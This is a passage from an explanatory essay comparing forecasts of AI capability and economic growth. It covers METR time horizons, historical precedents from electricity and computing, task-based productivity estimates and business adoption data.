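| Jack Clark | AI builds its successor without human involvement | About 60% by the end of 2028 |

The two Metaculus dates are four years apart despite coming from the same platform, so part of the difference between forecasts comes from the definition of advanced AI. Clark's company develops AI, so he knows the technology in detail and has a financial interest in it.

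One measure of AI capability is METR's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later estimated at least 16 hours for a version of Claude Mythos that it evaluated in March 2026, although it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

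The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings. That would happen in late 2027 at the recent rate and in late 2029 at the longer-term rate. The choice between the two rates therefore changes the date by only two years, far less than the gap between either date and FRI's median of 2050.

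An AI with a one-year horizon would still fail half of such tasks and might be poor at kinds of work that METR doesn't test. FRI's experts may be allowing for those weaknesses, or they may be too cautious. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), FRI concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

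### Electricity and computing as precedents

Even a correct forecast of AI's capabilities would not show how much they will increase economic growth. Economists often look to electricity to estimate that effect. Early electric factories still drove their machines from a central rotating shaft, so managers had to place similar machines side by side. In the 1910s, small motors gave each machine its own power. Factories could then arrange machines more efficiently, which led to the assembly line. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) puts the delay between the invention of electricity and its productivity gains at about thirty years.

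They compared the growth of labour productivity, which is output per unit of labour, before and during the spread of electricity and computing.

| Precedent | Annual growth before | During | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–1932) | 1.4% (1933–1938) | 1.3 points |
| Computing in the United States | 1.4% (1984–1995) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–2017) | 0.8 points |

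They forecast that AI will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the decade from 2024. By the end of the decade, productivity would be 8% to 14% higher than without AI. They expect this boost to fade once the whole economy has adopted AI, as happened with electricity and computing.

The calculation attributes the whole difference between two periods to one technology. The result also depends on the comparison period, and the gains rise to 1.5 and 1.0 points if the forecaster compares each boom with the average of the periods before and after it.

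The range of 0.8 to 1.3 also looks more precise than it is, because it comes from only two cases. If they were a random sample from a bell curve, a 95% prediction interval for the next technology would run from about −4.5 to 6.6 points. But they aren't a random sample. Aghion and Bunel took electricity from Europe and computing from the United States, and productivity accelerated in both cases. A dataset covering every major technology in every country would probably include weaker effects.

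The timing also depends on the choice of starting point. Aghion and Bunel start the thirty years in the 1990s, when machine learning gained prominence over hand-written rules, so they expect the gains in the mid-2020s. Starting from the Dartmouth conference would have put the gains in the 1980s, and starting from ChatGPT would put them in the 2050s.

Their second method starts from causes. It multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect by the share of those tasks where using it would be profitable, the average saving in labour costs, and labour's share of the value produced. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who developed the method, got a much lower estimate.

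| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Their highest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% | 68% |
| Share where AI would be profitable | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Labour cost savings | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| **Productivity gain over ten years** | **0.7%** | **6.8%** | **12.4%** |
| **Points a year** | **0.07** | **0.68** | **1.24** |

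The 23% comes from a study of computer vision at 2024 costs. Aghion and Bunel raise it to 50% because they expect computing to get 22% cheaper each year. If costs halved every year, about 80% of the affected tasks would be profitable to automate after a decade. Unlike with the 1920s, researchers can gather more evidence by waiting, since they can measure each of these inputs as AI spreads.

The causal estimate of 0.68 is reasonably close to the historical range, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. The causal method measures total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital), while the historical method measures labour productivity, which also rises when workers get more equipment. Neither method includes AI's effect on research.

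### Slow adoption or explosive growth

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University also expect AI to spread the way earlier technologies did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI's transformative effects "will be slow (on the timescale of decades)" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*).

They divide the process into three stages, which Jotwell illustrates with legal research. Building a new language model is invention, turning it into a research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. Each stage has its own limits. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that AI now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows innovation, as with self-driving cars, which took decades. He adds that organisations and sometimes laws have to change, and cites the electrification of factories.

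Aghion and Bunel used the same precedent to forecast gains within the decade. Both sides accept that reorganising factories took a long time, but they disagree about whether AI in the mid-2020s is more like electricity in 1890, with decades of reorganisation ahead, or electricity in 1920, just before productivity took off.

The case for explosive growth starts from what AI could do. *forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises an economic model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI automates all work within 20 years. In the model, growth rises about tenfold, to 18% a year, and wages fall by about 85%. The economy would then double roughly every four years, but its growth rate would still be below Davidson's 30% threshold.

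That result assumes full automation, so it can't show that full automation will happen within 20 years. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the calculation and still reject the assumption. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

AI could also raise growth by making research more productive, even if it doesn't automate everything. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) found that computer vision research based on deep learning used far more capital, such as computing equipment, than almost any other US research sector. If deep learning changed research elsewhere in the same way, US productivity growth could double. The increase would be permanent, unlike the temporary one Aghion and Bunel predict, but the estimate relies on standard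 growth models and a single field of research.

Electricity is a good precedent for AI as long as people still have to reorganise their workplaces around AI. Electric motors couldn't redesign factories, so managers had to work out the assembly line themselves. A sufficiently capable AI might be able to redesign a business, train its staff and write the software it needs. A forecast based on electricity would then overestimate how long AI takes to raise growth, although laws, construction and the need to win customers' trust could still cause delays.

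### How much have businesses gained?

Estimates of AI adoption depend on the survey question. In one survey cited by ENS (2026), the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% between early 2025 and early 2026. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on a US Census question. A forecaster who compared the first survey's 2025 figure with the Census's 2026 figure would wrongly conclude that adoption had fallen sharply.

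Wide adoption of AI also doesn't imply heavy use. According to Narayanan's slides, 40% of US adults use generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involve using it. He estimates that this raises labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that people get about 25% more done in the hours when they use AI. Customer service workers at one US firm reached about the same gain after three months with an AI assistant.

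McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180%, while releases of finished software rose by only 30% and downloads didn't rise to match. Faster coding doesn't help much if testing takes as long as before or customers don't want more software.

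ENS cites an estimate by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that labour productivity across the whole US economy was 1.9 percentage points above its 2015–2019 trend about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. That is roughly 0.7 points a year, just below the 0.8 points that Aghion and Bunel derived from the precedent of computing, so it might seem to confirm their forecast.

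But even Narayanan's highest estimate, 0.875%, would explain less than half of the 1.9 points. His figures may miss more recent use of AI, and productivity may have risen for other reasons, including changes since the pandemic. The economic data therefore fit either a moderate or a very small effect from AI. They rule out explosive growth so far, but they can't show what more capable systems would do.

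Precedents are currently more useful for predicting economic effects than capabilities. Researchers can test AI systems directly and follow their progress every few months, while the conjectures and scientific projects in Davidson's reference classes are only loosely similar to AI research. Businesses adopting AI face some of the problems factories faced when they adopted electricity. Precedents will lose some of their advantage in predicting economic effects if AI begins to solve those problems itself.

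### Is the disagreement about history?

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are mainly philosophical. They trace these disputes to three questions that they think science can't settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible, what time frame suits a technological forecast, and whether progress will accelerate, stay steady or stagnate.

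Their historical examples support the claim that the assumed trajectory matters. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated the growth of coal extraction and concluded in 1909 that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, a critic of such forecasts, preferred S-shaped curves, in which growth eventually levels off. In 2005, he used one to predict that the share of people using the Internet would stabilise at about 72%. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising. Both forecasts failed because the forecaster chose the curve's shape before knowing how the trend would continue.

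Fisher and Severini describe trajectory by comparing how fast innovations arrive with how fast the bottlenecks that hold them back do. Progress accelerates when innovations come faster and stagnates when bottlenecks do. Sceptics of a transformation can cite evidence suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Those who expect one can reply that AI will do more of the research.

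The forecasts in this section allow a rough test of their argument.

| Comparison | Results | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, counting years or research | 4% or 8% by 2036 | Assumed trajectory |
| Davidson, starting in 1956 or 2000 | 4.2% or 4.8% by 2036 | Time frame |
| Davidson, first-trial probability of 1/1000 or 1/100 | 1.5% or 8.9% by 2036 | Expected difficulty of AGI |
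| Acemoglu or Aghion and Bunel | 0.07 or 0.68 points a year | Number of affected tasks, and costs |
| Aghion and Bunel or Korinek and Suh | About 1 extra point, or total growth of 18% a year | Whether AI automates all work |

Trajectory makes a large difference when Davidson counts research instead of years. It also distinguishes a temporary productivity boost from explosive growth. The starting date hardly matters in his framework when the first-trial probability is 1/300. His largest source of uncertainty is how hard it was likely to be to develop AGI, which Fisher and Severini's three questions don't directly cover.

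Acemoglu's disagreement with Aghion and Bunel is an even clearer exception. Both sides forecast productivity over the same ten years with the same formula, and neither assumes an intelligence explosion. Their forecasts still differ by a factor of ten because they use different estimates of which tasks AI can affect, what it costs and how much labour it saves. More data could settle most of these differences.

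Data can also narrow the disagreement about bottlenecks. If software releases and sales begin to catch up with the increase in coding, the obstacles in that industry are weakening. If coding keeps getting faster while releases barely change, Narayanan and Kapoor's account looks stronger for software, even if AI systems continue to improve on every capability test.
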